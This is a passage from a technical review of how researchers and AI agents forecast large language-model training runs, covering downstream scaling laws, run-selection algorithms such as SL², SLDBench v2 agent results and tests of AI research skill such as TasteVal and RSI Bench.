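Here $b$ and $a+b$ are the lowest and highest possible scores, $L_0$ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and $k$ sets its steepness ($k$ is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls). The loss is often measured on the correct answers to the test questions rather than on general text. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the score. If accuracy rises by 30 points while loss falls by 0.2, an error of 0.05 in the loss forecast shifts the predicted accuracy by 7.5 points.

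Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad Q = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Here $Q$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with four options per question, and one with ten times the compute scores 55%. Then $Q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and $-\log Q$ falls by 43%, from 1.61 to 0.92. By the formula, it would fall by another 43% with each further tenfold increase in compute, giving scores of about 70% and then 81%.

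They fitted each method to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Method | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct power law | 1.96% | 1.5 points |
| Direct law with one break | 2.71% | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, S-shaped curve | 6.35% | 4.7 points |
| Two steps, straight line | 6.67% | 4.4 points |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound from one step to the next. They describe the figures as averages over all their benchmarks, but the two direct averages exactly match the averages for five multiple-choice tests in their more detailed results. Over all twelve benchmarks, the direct power law had an average relative error of 4.7%. The error on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6% on a science test to 13% on a programming test, and was nearly 10% on GSM8K, a set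 of school mathematics problems.

The direct method therefore looks better for short extrapolations of scores, at least on multiple-choice tests. It may help less with choosing between methods. One of the eight approaches in *DataDecide* also went directly from compute to accuracy and did not rank the datasets substantially better.

### Which benchmarks scale predictably

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe. Scores on the other 28 got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

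The same task can also give different results in different studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from how researchers set up the test, and better experiments could remove it.

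Much of the response to this pessimism is about how to score the small models. Accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong, so it can stay at chance while the model slowly gives the right answer more probability. *DataDecide* ranked datasets by the probability small models gave to the right answer, but still judged the large models by accuracy. Scoring the small models this way raised the share of correct choices between datasets from about chance to 80% on two programming benchmarks, but left it close to chance on two mathematics benchmarks. The probability score also lost its advantage as the small models approached the target size, where accuracy usually predicted better.

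Predictability also depends on the task. In *DataDecide*, very small runs could rank datasets on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but BoolQ was barely predictable until the runs were almost as large as the target. The more predictable tasks had little variation between repeated runs or large differences between datasets. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they say extrapolation is reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between tasks.

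These results are compatible with the 39% figure. Krajewski and colleagues studied twelve popular benchmarks, used models of up to 17 billion parameters and discarded scores near chance, all of which should make scaling look smoother. An agent cannot assume that a new benchmark will scale as smoothly, and if the small models all fail it, the agent has no trend to extrapolate.

### Learning from other people's models

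A developer can also predict scores without training a new set of pilot models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built scaling laws from about 100 public models. Their main analysis used 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in a similar way.

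Public models are hard to compare by compute, because some developers use it much more efficiently than others. Ruan and colleagues therefore began with scores on standard benchmarks. They found that three numbers per model were enough to explain about 97% of the variation in these scores. The numbers roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Within a family, each tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

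$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

Here $S$ is the set of three ability numbers, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability. A second formula, shared by all families, converts $S$ into the score on a harder task through an S-shaped curve. To forecast a new model's score, a developer would test a few smaller models from its family, extend the straight line to the new model's compute, and apply the shared formula.

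Having many models makes it easier to predict abilities that seem to appear suddenly, because they fill in the gaps between the sizes in any one family. Ruan and colleagues found that several such abilities followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, using models weaker than GPT-3.5.

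The GPT-4 result is less of a forecast than it sounds, because the prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. Before a target run, a developer doesn't have those scores and must extrapolate them too. The shared formula could also fail for a model trained in a way that no public model has been.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Judging methods by loss makes sense only if models with the same loss have similar abilities. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). For a given training dataset, a single curve related loss on general text to loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the model's size, optimizer settings or even basic design hardly moved the curve, but changing the training data moved it a lot.

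The table shows their results for Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a very different design. The models have about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Design and training data | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Llama, The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Mamba, The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 |

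The two designs performed almost identically when they trained on the same data. However, the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same loss on general text but very different losses on the benchmarks. Most of that difference came from MMLU, which covers academic subjects. The C4 model was slightly better on two of the other four benchmarks.

Even with fixed data, there are exceptions. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) studied models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Adding experts without using more of them per token kept lowering the training loss and improving scores on knowledge and common-sense tests. But beyond a certain number of experts, performance on mathematics problems got worse. Further training with reinforcement learning did not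 remove the effect.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that loss and test errors on tasks such as world knowledge were closely related, however many experts the models left unused. This mostly agrees with Nakamura and colleagues, who saw the relationship fail only in mathematics. Many current models use experts, so an agent that tunes their number by loss alone could make a model worse at mathematics without noticing.

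### When an agent changes the data

If an agent changes the training data, it can no longer use loss alone to judge whether the model improved. A model usually has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so the ranking of two datasets can depend on the test text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two training datasets, C4 and RedPajama, by how well models trained on each answered questions about conversations at a given loss. Which dataset looked better depended on whether they measured the loss on C4 or on computer code.

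The agent must then rely on benchmark scores, which are noisier and harder to extrapolate. For this reason, Lourie and colleagues limit their advice about small experiments to changes in the model. Yet most of the gains may come from changes to the data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports an experiment that combined public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. With $10^{19}$ FLOP per run, better data gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and better model designs gave 3.7. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

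According to the podcast's article, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt remarked that automated researchers could simply test many improvements of this kind by training models on different data and comparing the results. The success rate of about 80% in *DataDecide* supports this. However, the gains from data may not carry over to large models. Strict filtering helps a small model use its limited capacity well, but a large model can learn from more text, and a heavily filtered dataset may force it to train on the same text many times.

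In the experiment, OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, gave better results than the much larger Pile. According to the article, the Pile should win at larger scales, where OpenWebText would run out. An agent that compared the two only in small runs would choose OpenWebText, which is probably the wrong dataset for a large run.

### Failures that appear only in large runs

Every forecast so far assumes that the target run trains normally, but large runs can become unstable with hyperparameters that worked well in small ones. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that small models can reproduce two such failures at higher learning rates.

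Both failures involve logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities or weights. In one, the logits that determine the attention weights between tokens grow until nearly all the attention goes to a single token. In the other, the logits for the next token drift to extreme values. Fixes that developers had used in large models also worked in the small ones.

Wortsman and colleagues even predicted a training failure. They measured how the attention logits grew with model size, extrapolated the trend, and predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained that model, and it did become unstable. This method works for a known problem that builds up gradually, when researchers know which quantity to measure. Their study covered slow failures but not loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss.

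Some failures also appear only in long runs. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) describe "time-bomb" failures, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the usual amount for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training, and then the one with the higher rate failed.

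The cause was rounding error. As the logits for the next token grew, low-precision numbers could no longer accurately represent the differences between them. Calculating the output layer at higher precision prevented the failure in the runs studied. A pilot run of normal length would not have revealed the problem, which appeared in the failing run's loss curve only late in training.

Spikes can also continue late into a large run. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that only 52% of the loss spikes in its 32-billion-parameter model came in the first 40% of training. In an earlier model of similar design, the vast majority came by that point. The developers handled instability by restarting training and rolling back to earlier checkpoints, which uses compute that is not included in a scaling law.

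Instability also affects the choice between methods. The Dwarkesh Podcast article argues that much research on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible, not because it saved compute. For example, normalizing the inputs to attention may do little for a small model's loss at an ordinary learning rate, yet prevent a large model from failing. An agent that ranks changes by loss in ordinary pilot runs might remove it as useless. To see its value, the agent would have to train small models at high learning rates, and some of them for much longer than usual.

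## How well agents find scaling laws and choose experiments

Agents are fairly good at fitting a scaling law to results that someone else has collected. They do much worse when they must also choose which pilot runs to spend their budget on. Meng and colleagues call the first task passive discovery and the second active discovery. Their benchmark, SLDBench v2, compares the two on the same hidden runs.

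### Laws from finished experiments

RE-Bench (2024), an early test from the evaluation organisation METR, included a scaling-law task. According to Meng and colleagues, the test measured research engineering by progress relative to human experts.

The original SLDBench covered only scaling laws. Meng and colleagues report that it had eight scenarios and gave the agent every result at the start, so the agent only had to find a formula and fit it. SLDAgent, which revises the formula and the fitting program together, extrapolated better on these tasks than the established laws people had derived.

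That is a success, but it doesn't account for the cost of the pilot runs. Near-optimal fits can give different predictions for the target run, so a developer also needs to know which additional run would distinguish between them.

### SL², an algorithm that chooses pilot runs

An ordinary algorithm can choose pilot runs if it is given the formula. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called SL² ("Scaling Laws, Spend Less"). It starts with a list of possible runs, the cost of each, and the large runs it has to predict. It first selects a few of the cheapest runs, 2.5 for each parameter in the formula, and then picks the rest one at a time.

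Before each purchase, SL² fits the formula from 64 starting points, which can produce several different solutions. It groups the solutions that make similar predictions for the target runs and keeps the best-fitting one from each group. Each of these candidate fits gets a weight $w_k$, which is higher the better it matches the results so far. For a single target run, the uncertainty is then

$$V = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k s_k^2}_{\text{within fits}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar f)^2}_{\text{between fits}}$$

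Here $f_k$ is the forecast from fit $k$, $\bar f$ is the weighted average of the forecasts, and $s_k$ measures how far $f_k$ could move if the fitted numbers shifted slightly. With several target runs, SL² averages $V$ over them.

Suppose two fits have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, predict losses of 2.00 and 1.90, and have $s_k$ values of 0.01 and 0.03. The variance within the fits is 0.00042, and the variance between them is 0.0024, about 85% of the total. The most useful next run is probably one for which the two fits predict clearly different losses. A run for which they predict the same loss would leave most of the uncertainty, however little compute it used.

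SL² estimates how much each possible run $x$ would reduce $V$ on average, and divides that by a power of the run's cost $c$:

$$S(x) = \frac{\Delta V(x)}{c(x)^{0.4}}$$

The algorithm picks the highest-scoring run that fits in its remaining budget. With an exponent of 0.4, a run that uses 100 times as much of the budget as another has to reduce the uncertainty only 6.3 times as much to get the same score. With an exponent of 1, it would have to reduce the uncertainty 100 times as much, and the algorithm would pick too many small runs. With an exponent of 0, the algorithm would ignore how much of the budget each run uses and would use up a small budget on a few large runs. Li and colleagues tried exponents of 0 and 1, and both did worse than 0.4 at every budget.

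SL² was tested on eight collections of finished runs, with 65 formulas in total. For six of the collections, the largest budget was 10% of the compute used by all the available runs. At that budget, SL² reached an average R² of 0.80 on the target runs, compared with about 0.75 for a fit to all the data, 0.27 for choosing runs at random, and 0.21 for choosing the runs that used the least compute first. For the other two collections, where compute varied less between runs, the largest budget was 50%.

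Fitting fewer runs can work better because no formula is exactly right, and many small runs can pull the curve towards their own trend and away from the trend at large scale. Avoiding small runs is not enough, though. Across all eight collections, the average R² was 0.32 for a fit to the half of the runs that used the least compute, 0.61 for the half that used the most, and 0.79 for the runs SL² chose.

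A simpler method, which also aims at the target runs but considers only the single best fit, did almost as well as SL² on the six collections, averaging 0.79. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing runs that would improve the forecast for the target, and less from tracking rival fits.

For each of the six collections from the original SLDBench, Li and colleagues gave SL² the ten formulas that ranked highest on the benchmark's leaderboard, a large advantage that an agent with a new problem lacks. They also left out a task on which the formulas fitted badly even with all the data. They note that SL² may be unreliable when the formula is badly wrong, for example when the trend changes abruptly beyond the pilot runs. Their averages count any R² below −1 as −1, which hides how bad the worst forecasts were.

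Another way to save compute is to stop unpromising runs early. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that trains every model briefly, predicts how low each model's loss could still go, and continues training only the most promising ones. Selecting by current loss instead would favour small models, which improve fastest at the start. Schram and colleagues report compute savings of up to 98.7% compared with training every model to the end. They fitted their scaling law within a range of compute chosen in advance, so the savings may not carry over to forecasts far beyond the pilot runs.

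### How SLDBench v2 makes agents pay

In SLDBench v2, the agent has to find the formula and choose the runs. Meng and colleagues collected 127 scenarios from public data and found 60 in which choosing runs involved a real trade-off between cost and information. They kept 30 of these, which contain 339,092 recorded results from 14 sources. The catalogues list between 40 and 118,480 results that the agent can buy. In the typical task, the most expensive result costs 9,510 times as much as the cheapest.

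Most tasks group the runs, for example by model design. The agent has to submit one formula for all the groups, but the fitted numbers can differ between them. It has an hour, two processors and no internet access. It has no spending limit, and on spending it is told only that the benchmark reports the amount alongside accuracy.

In the passive version of each task, the agent is given every result in the catalogue. The hidden runs are the same in both versions, so the difference in score measures how much the agent loses by choosing its own data.

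Meng and colleagues tested eight agent systems, each made up of a language model and the command-line program it works through. Each system attempted every task three times per setting, for a total of 720 attempts in each setting. For comparison, they also fitted a fixed reference law to the whole catalogue. This law is a sum of power laws with separate parameters for each group.

### What agents lose by choosing their own data

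In the table, a failed attempt has an R² of zero or less, or no usable score. Cost is the median share of the full catalogue's cost that a system spent. The last column gives the share of tasks on which a system's three active attempts included both a positive and a negative R².

| System | Passive median R² | Active median R² | Cost | Failed active attempts | Repeats disagree in sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
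| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% | 22% | 20% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% | 33% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% | 34% | 47% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% | 40% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% | 38% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% | 36% | 33% |
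| Reference law | 0.455 | 0.455 | 100% | – | – |

The systems performed almost identically when they were given all the data, with median scores between 0.72 and 0.75. When they had to choose their own experiments within a budget, the medians ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. A system's score with all the data was a poor predictor of its score when choosing experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had the best median on the first task and the second worst on the second. A developer who selects an agent for its skill at fitting finished results could therefore end up with one that is poor at choosing experiments.

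An R² of 0.75 means the typical error is half the typical spread of the hidden results around their average. At 0.57 the error is about two-thirds of that spread, and at 0.24 it is nearly nine-tenths. So even the passive forecasts are far from precise. Only 19.3% of passive attempts and 8.2% of active ones scored above 0.9.

The drop came mostly from more frequent failures. Across all systems, the share of failed attempts rose from 11.4% to 31.7%, but 46.4% of active attempts still scored above 0.5.

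In 67 active attempts, the agent bought the entire catalogue and so had the same data as in the passive setting. These attempts scored about as well as the matching passive ones, so the losses in the active setting came from the data agents didn't buy rather than from the purchasing procedure itself.

The same agent often got very different results when it repeated a task. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent system, but the sign of its R² still changed between repeats on a fifth of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the most, yet on a third of tasks its largest error in three attempts was more than ten times its smallest. Meng and colleagues suggest that an early batch of results can lead an agent towards the wrong formula and influence the rest of the attempt.

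Taking the best of three attempts on each task raises the active medians to between 0.56 and 0.76. For the best systems, that is about as good as a typical passive attempt, so the agents can often find a good law with data they choose themselves. But picking the best attempt requires the hidden results, which a developer would not have before the target run.

### What the agents bought

Every system preferred cheap runs. Hy4-Preview typically bought 40% of the candidates for 3.4% of the cost of buying them all. The systems usually began with cheap runs and moved to more expensive ones, which is sensible if they use the later runs to test conclusions drawn from the early ones.

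Systems that spent less generally had a larger rise in failures (rank correlation −0.83 across the eight systems). But spending explains only part of the difference. Kimi K3 had a median score of 0.555 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0.235, though their median costs were almost the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending also varied widely, from less than 1% of the full cost in 22% of its attempts to more than 90% in 28%.

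Claude Opus 5.5 got the best median score for 4% of the full cost. It typically bought about a fifth of the candidate experiments, fewer than any other system. Within each group, it also moved furthest up the price range between its first batch and its last. These choices may help explain its success, but a comparison of eight systems cannot separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at choosing the formula.

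### An exponent that the agent never tested

The clearest failure was on an image segmentation task, in which a model labels each part of an image. The catalogue had 173 runs in 22 groups, one for each combination of 11 model designs and two training objectives. The agent had to predict the error of models trained on 0.64 to 3.07 billion samples, but no run in the catalogue used more than 0.64 billion.

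In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro bought all eight runs in each of four cheap groups. In 14 other groups it bought only two, with 1.28 million and 3.07 million samples. It then used the same exponent everywhere:

$$\hat{y}_g = E_g + A_g D^{-0.05}$$

Here $\hat{y}_g$ is the predicted error for group $g$, $D$ is the number of samples, and $E_g$ and $A_g$ are fitted separately for each group. The attempt used 78 runs and 4.4% of the full cost, and scored −10.8. Its squared error was nearly 12 times that of guessing the average of the hidden results.

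Two runs can fix $E_g$ and $A_g$ but give no information about the exponent. If the curve passes through both runs, the predicted improvement from 1.28 million to 3.07 billion samples is the improvement between the two runs multiplied by

$$\frac{1 - 2400^{-\alpha}}{1 - 2.4^{-\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the exponent. The numbers 2,400 and 2.4 are the increases in $D$ from the smaller run to the target and to the other run. The next table shows the predictions for an invented group whose error falls from 0.90 to 0.88 between its two runs.

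| Assumed exponent | Multiplier | Predicted error at 3.07 billion samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.84 |

All three curves fit the two runs perfectly. Noise adds to the problem, because an error of 0.01 in the measured improvement shifts the forecast by 0.075 when the exponent is 0.05.

The 14 groups that had only two runs each accounted for 96.4% of the squared error. The typical error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the worst of these groups, but 0.01 in another. The shared exponent therefore worked for some model designs and failed for others, and the agent had run no experiments that could show which. Meng and colleagues note that a few larger runs in these groups could have tested the assumption of a shared exponent. The agent had no spending limit that would have prevented those runs.

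A separate case study suggests that agents make similar assumptions in their own experiments. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier on a small benchmark, then used the same settings on a larger one and didn't recheck them until a person prompted it. Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images, had lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the small benchmark but raised it by 0.77 points on the larger one. The number of image categories changed along with the model size, so scale alone may not explain the reversal, but the agent had not considered either change.

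The case study recommends recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important ones whenever those conditions change. An agent could do the same with a fitted exponent.

### A missing combination of settings

The lowest score that Meng and colleagues discuss, −83.3, came from Hy4-Preview on a task about language models trained on OpenWebText. The runs covered 15 combinations of batch size and learning rate. The agent obtained 51 results from 13 of these combinations, and 30 of the 51 were for a batch size of 2. The two combinations it never sampled, batch sizes of 64 and 128 at a learning rate of 0.0001, both appeared among the hidden runs.

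The agent had seen larger batches at other learning rates, but their effect can be quite different at this one because the best learning rate usually depends on the batch size. A formula fitted without the missing combinations depends on an untested assumption about how the two settings interact, which then affects the extrapolation to larger scale.

Two of the other 23 attempts at this task also missed a combination. One of them, by Kimi K3, obtained 135 results but still scored −10.6, because none of those results covered the missing combination.

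A short program could have caught this mistake by counting the combinations of settings and reporting any from which the agent had bought no runs. This would have required no extra purchases, because the catalogue lists every run's settings before the agent buys anything. Across all tasks, 16.7% of active attempts covered every group but lost some of the independent variation in the settings, and another 10.7% missed at least one group.

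R² can exaggerate how bad such failures are. It compares the error with the spread of the hidden results, so if those results are close together, even a modest error in loss gives a very negative score. The segmentation failure was still large, but the score of −83.3 alone doesn't show how far off the predicted losses were.

### Why a wide range of scale matters most

Meng and colleagues fitted the reference law to runs chosen by four simple rules, to separate the choice of runs from the choice of formula. The first rule was to buy the cheapest runs first, and the second was to buy at random. The third was to go through the groups in turn and buy the cheapest remaining run in each. The fourth, the price-spread rule, was to follow the same group order but buy the cheapest run in a group, then the most expensive, then one from the middle, and so on. The table gives the median R².

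| Share of full cost | Cheapest first | Random | Cheapest in each group | Price spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.81 | −0.08 | −1.46 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Covering every group with low-compute runs was the worst rule at every budget below 100%. The failed segmentation attempt used almost the same plan. Choosing runs at random did about as well as spreading them across compute levels, so the exact plan seems to matter less than including some high-compute runs.

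The calculation that Lourie and colleagues use for tuning errors explains the result. If a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes to two runs and extrapolated to 2,400 times the scale of the smaller one, the forecast error depends on how far apart the runs are. When the larger run is only 2.4 times the size of the smaller, independent noise of 1% in each produces a forecast error of about 12%. When the larger run is 240 times the size, the error falls to about 1.5%. Getting that wider spacing in the segmentation task would have meant replacing the run with 3.07 million samples with one that had 307 million, which would have taken about 100 times the compute.

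Small runs in a group are usually close together in scale, so they show roughly where the curve starts but not how steeply it falls. An agent with a small compute budget should therefore consider measuring fewer groups over a wider range. It can then apply a shared exponent to the remaining groups, as long as it checks some of them with at least one larger run each. Claude Opus 5.5 missed at least one group in 20% of its attempts, more often than any other system, but still had the best median.

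The experiments on SL² support the same conclusion. Its strongest results came from a mixture of runs chosen for their effect on the target forecast. Choosing only the runs that needed the least compute gave poor results even when the formula was good. An agent could propose several formulas of its own and then use SL² as a tool, but neither paper tests that combination.

### Deciding which runs to finish

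Agents also have to decide whether a run they have started is worth finishing. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 682 real runs to test whether language models can predict the rest of a run from its first 20%. The models were also given each run's settings, description and code. Because they predicted later points in the same run, the study does not test extrapolation to a larger model.

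The skill score is 0 for repeating the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On loss curves from pre-training and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, compared with 0.62 for the best program that saw only the curve. The language models had a larger advantage on reinforcement learning, where reward curves are noisier. The best language model scored 0.43, compared with 0.13 for the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison.

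Zhao and colleagues then let the two models work as agents, with files, Python and up to twenty turns. This cost two to five times as much as asking for a forecast directly, and up to 18 times as much when the agents could also search literature and code. The skill score changed by at most 0.11, and the only clear gains were for Claude Opus 5 on fine-tuning runs. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar past runs helped far more, cutting its error on loss curves by 39%. As in SLDBench v2, having the right results helped more than doing extra analysis.

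A numerical program given the same three past runs did slightly better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, so language models are not the only forecasters that benefit from past runs. But a language model can also use a description of a change that has not yet affected the loss curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after step 150, beyond the part of the curve shown to the forecasters. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in this change. Picking the run that was ahead at the end of the visible curve was right 46% of the time.

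In a replay of ten pre-training sweeps (sets of runs that vary a few settings), GPT-5.6 Sol used forecasts to pick one run per sweep to continue after 20% of training. The gap between its pick's final loss and the best final loss averaged no more than 1% of the sweep's range of losses. Continuing the runs with the lowest loss so far would have taken about 50% more training to match this result in one group of sweeps and about 75% more in the other. The forecasts gave no such advantage in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. An agent could use pre-training forecasts to save money on tuning at each model size, but it would still have to choose which sizes to train.

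### How far the benchmark results carry over

The 31.7% failure rate on SLDBench v2 probably overstates how often agents would fail on ordinary scaling-law problems, such as predicting the loss of a standard language model. Meng and colleagues kept only the 30 of 60 eligible tasks on which the reference law scored 0.8 or less. Twelve of those 30 come from a single collection and mainly concern scores on tests such as BoolQ, which are harder to predict than loss.

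The same selection makes the agents look better against the reference law. All eight systems beat it in the passive setting, by 0.27 to 0.30. The four strongest also beat it in the active setting, although they typically used 4% to 35% of the data, measured by cost, while the reference law was fitted to all of it. These results show that agents can find better formulas than a fixed sum of power laws on problems where that sum does badly, but not that they choose their data efficiently.

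The active results are harder to interpret because agents had no spending limit. An agent could have bought everything and matched its passive score, but it was told that its spending would be reported and was not told how much accuracy was worth. Some of the failures may therefore come from spending too little, which a developer could reduce by setting a minimum budget or stating how much a wrong forecast would matter. The benchmark did not vary these instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

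Replaying recorded runs also differs from doing the whole job. The agent can't propose a run that nobody has made, even if that run would settle the question, but it doesn't have to write training code, tune each model or notice that a run has gone wrong. An agent doing the whole job would have more freedom to design good experiments, but it could also make more mistakes in running them.

The hidden runs in SLDBench v2 are often fairly close in scale to the runs in the catalogue. In the typical task, the median hidden run uses 7.4 times as much compute as the median catalogue run, and the ratio ranges from 1.9 to 218 across tasks. Even consistently good scores would therefore be weak evidence that agents can predict the result of a 4,900-fold scale-up, as in the Chinchilla-sized example.

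Meng and colleagues also report no results for people. The benchmark shows that agents often fail at active discovery, but not whether human researchers would choose better runs or make better forecasts if they had the same catalogue and an hour to work.

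## What tests of AI research skill say about scaling up

SLDBench v2 does not compare AI agents with people, but several other tests from 2026 do, on the task of improving language models. On one of them, the best agent now beats experts. Nearly all of these tests score agents on improving a model at one small scale, where they see the result within minutes or hours. Predicting a large run is a different skill, and an agent that does very well on these tests could still be poor at it.

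### Better than experts at 40 GPU-hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and interprets their results. To separate this from programming skill, it splits the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model under test, describes experiments in words and never writes or runs the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment, runs it on one H100 GPU and reports back.

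The eight tasks include pre-training language models and choosing pre-training data. Each attempt gets 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to play the Researcher with the same budget and the same Coder. They used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours of GPU time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers vary greatly between tasks. The scoring method also exaggerates differences in both directions, because the weaker attempt counts as having used all 40 hours even if it reached its final score earlier.

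Agents have improved faster at reducing the compute needed to reach a given result than at reaching better results. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months.

None of this requires extrapolation, because scoring usually takes under ten minutes and the Researcher sees a validation score for each submission before designing the next experiment. It may try an idea in a short run before a longer one, but if the longer run disappoints, it can go back and try something else, which a developer who has committed to a target run usually can't do.

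The scale is also very small. At an H100's full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, 40 hours allows 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and real training runs well below that speed. All the compute in a TasteVal attempt would therefore be barely enough for the single 1-billion-parameter pilot run in the first section's example, and the target run there takes over 4,000 times as much compute.

One part of TasteVal does test prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the description of an experiment from an earlier attempt and the scores of the experiments before it, then asked them to predict its score. They measured errors relative to the usual change from one score to the next. Over 1,173 experiments, repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation alone would give at least 0.21. The best models' errors were about halfway between. That is real forecasting skill, but the earlier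 experiments came from the same attempt on the same GPU, so it is weak evidence that the models could predict across a jump in scale.

In another variation, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the quick feedback on four tasks by hiding the scoring method and the validation scores, so the Researcher had to build its own measure of progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. But if the drops are real, about half of the measured efficiency depends on feedback that a developer doesn't have when planning a target run. Opus 4.5's own tests also often predicted the real scores poorly.

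### Weaker results on pre-training

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a broader test on which agents do less well. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them. In each of the 45 tasks, the agent starts from a working baseline and has at most 12 hours of H100 time. Its score is the share of the gap it closes between the baseline and the best possible result, measured on a hidden test. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap to 100%.

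GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average across all tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training tasks, which seems a bad sign for using agents to plan large pre-training runs.

The pre-training score may understate agents' skill. Yi and Gosai give zero loss as an example of a best possible result, but no language model can reach it. Suppose a task used that standard and its baseline was the pilot run, with a loss of 2.53. A model that reached the floor of 1.82 would score only 28%. A score of 6.2% would mean a loss about 0.16 below the baseline, and by the corrected Chinchilla numbers, achieving that by scaling alone would take about four times the compute. The pre-training scores therefore can't be compared directly with the scores in other areas.

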